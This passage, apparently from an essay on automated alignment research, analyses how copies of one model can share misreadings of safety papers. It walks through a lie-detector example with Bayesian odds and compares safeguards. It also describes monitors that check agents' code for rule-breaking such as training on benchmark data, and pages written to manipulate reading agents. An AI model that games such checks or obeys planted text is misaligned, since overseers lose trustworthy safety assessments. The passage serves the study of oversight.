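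The inference about missing papers is well supported, since a reader can't see what a review has left out. This is a problem even without any pressure from training. The inference about shared misreadings is less certain. LLMs make many of the same screening errors, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how often they misread the same alignment paper.

### Five summaries with the same misreading

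Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which agents write ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong. Summaries can also share an error, even when the papers they summarize are sound.

Suppose five teams each test a different lie detector, and every detector works on lies that researchers instructed a model to tell. None of the five papers tests uninstructed lies. One LLM summarises all five and each time leaves out that the lies were instructed. The agent assembling the safety assessment receives five statements that a detector "catches lies", each with a real citation and a correct percentage. It counts them as five independent findings that detectors catch uninstructed lies.

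Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that detectors work on uninstructed lies. The agent assumes that if detectors do work, every summary will say so, and that if they don't, each summary still has a 25% chance of saying they do because of a misreading. One positive summary then raises the odds that detectors work from 1:1 to 1 / 0.25, or 4:1. The effect of all five summaries depends on how their errors are related.

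| Assumption about misreadings | Chance that all five are wrong, if detectors don't work | Odds that detectors work | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1% | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |
| Partly shared | about 10% | about 10:1 | 91% |
| Fully shared | 25% | 4:1 | 80% |

In the partly shared case, there is a 10% chance that the model misreads every paper of this kind. Otherwise, it misreads each one independently with probability 1/6. Any one summary still has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 25% chance of being wrong, so a test of single summaries would give the same error rate in all three cases. But the doubt left after five summaries is about 90 times as large as in the independent case. More summaries would hardly help, because the odds can never rise above 1 / 0.1, or 10:1.

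Even 80% is too high in this example, because the papers contain no direct evidence about uninstructed lies. Anyone who read them would stay close to 50%.

Removing duplicate sources wouldn't fix this, because the five papers are all different. Checking the citations and percentages wouldn't either, because they are correct. But because the errors are shared, someone who reads one of the papers and notices the missing condition has good reason to look for it in the other four. If the errors were independent, one check would reveal much less about the rest.

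### The case for using agents

Agents can read far more than people can. Claude read about 3,000 papers for the newcomer's database described earlier, which would take a person months. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running a research agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. At that price, a team can afford to repeat a search with different terms or check every reference in a review. The team should then miss fewer papers, though reading more won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

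Agents can also test what they read. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better choosing their own workflow than following fixed steps. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, the agents often ran a small, quick experiment before a full one. In Chen and colleagues' system, training a model takes about 30 minutes, so if a method recommended in the survey doesn't work, the benchmark scores will probably show it the same day.

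This is a strong reply to Bowkis and colleagues for problems with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues make this point and add that their results may not apply to research that is harder to check. Experiments also can't correct every literature error. A successful experiment doesn't show that the idea is new, and a test that leaves out uninstructed lies doesn't show whether a detector catches them.

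A later summary of Wen and colleagues' results could easily mislead an agent. In their study, agents trained a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On a scale where 0 means no better than the weaker model and 1 means as good as a model trained on correct labels, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. But the 0.97 was for small models on one set of chat data. For a test on a production model, the researchers used another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It would therefore be wrong to write that the 0.97 method failed in production, or to cite 0.97 as if it applied to large models.

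Human reviewers miss work too. Elicit found some studies that reviewers had overlooked in completed reviews, and the experts who reviewed the "resonance graph" proposal missed its source. Human researchers also seldom publish their failed attempts, while agents' logs record all of theirs. If teams shared those logs, future agents could find negative results that are now almost impossible to search for.

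Without a fair comparison, the evidence doesn't show that agents' literature reviews contain more errors than people's. Such a comparison would give both the same alignment question, combine all the papers they found, and have experts check both reviews against the full set. The stronger concern is that agents' errors are more alike. Five human reviewers have read different papers and had different training, while five copies of one model may differ only in their prompts and some randomness.

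### Which safeguards address shared errors?

Many safeguards reduce the average number of errors without making the remaining errors less similar to one another. For example, running the same model again can catch a random error, but if the model tends to ignore experimental conditions, the second summary will probably omit them too.

| Safeguard | Papers that every agent missed | Misreadings that every agent shares |
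|---|---|---|
| Running the same model again | Rarely helps | Rarely helps |
| Using a different model | Helps if it also searches differently | Helps if it doesn't make the same mistake |
| Searching another index or following citations | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Checking quotations with a script | Doesn't help | Catches altered text only |
| Having a person read the key sources | Helps if the person knows other work | Helps |
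| Running a new experiment | Rarely helps | Helps if it tests the missing condition |

The table is a judgement based on how each safeguard works, as nobody seems to have compared them on alignment reviews. Using a different model is probably the least predictable safeguard, given how many errors models shared in the screening tests. A team could measure its value by having two models summarise a sample of papers and asking a person to count the misreadings they share.

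Chen and colleagues' system has several checks, but they address risks other than literature errors. One monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads each agent's code to make sure it follows the rules, such as not training on benchmark data. Another compares the code with the agent's write-up, which must cite at least five references. As Chen and colleagues describe them, neither monitor compares the references with the papers themselves. Such a check would be simple to add, but a person or a different model should do at least some of it.

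Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings between agents. Giving each agent a copy of all the findings to browse worked better than keyword search or a remote search tool. Browsing helped agents discover results they wouldn't have known to search for. These were early trials, and the findings came from the agents' own experiments rather than published work, but a local collection of alignment papers and forum posts might help in the same way. The collection would need to be broad, because all the agents would miss whatever it left out.

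Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks for safety assessments. These are diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. In the lie detector example, a network could link all five findings to whether the model summarised the papers correctly, so doubt about the summaries would lower confidence in all five. The method only works for links that somebody thought to include, so each finding should be recorded with its source, the experiment behind it and the model that summarised it.

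They also suggest that agents could periodically produce a small set of new results that captures what a large body of research has found. People could check this set more thoroughly. But it could still leave out whatever the agents' original search missed, so it would need a separate search for contrary evidence.

Deliberate manipulation can also cause shared errors. Someone could write a page or paper to mislead the agents that read it, and copies of one model would probably respond similarly. Agents should therefore treat a source's text as evidence to assess, never as instructions, and an important claim shouldn't depend on a single unchecked source.

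A person with limited time will probably do the most good by checking the claims that the decision depends on. If a safety assessment depends on five claims from the literature, they can read the papers cited for those claims and search for work that contradicts them, using different search terms from the agents'. That might take a day or two, but deploying a model because of a misread paper would be much worse than the delay.
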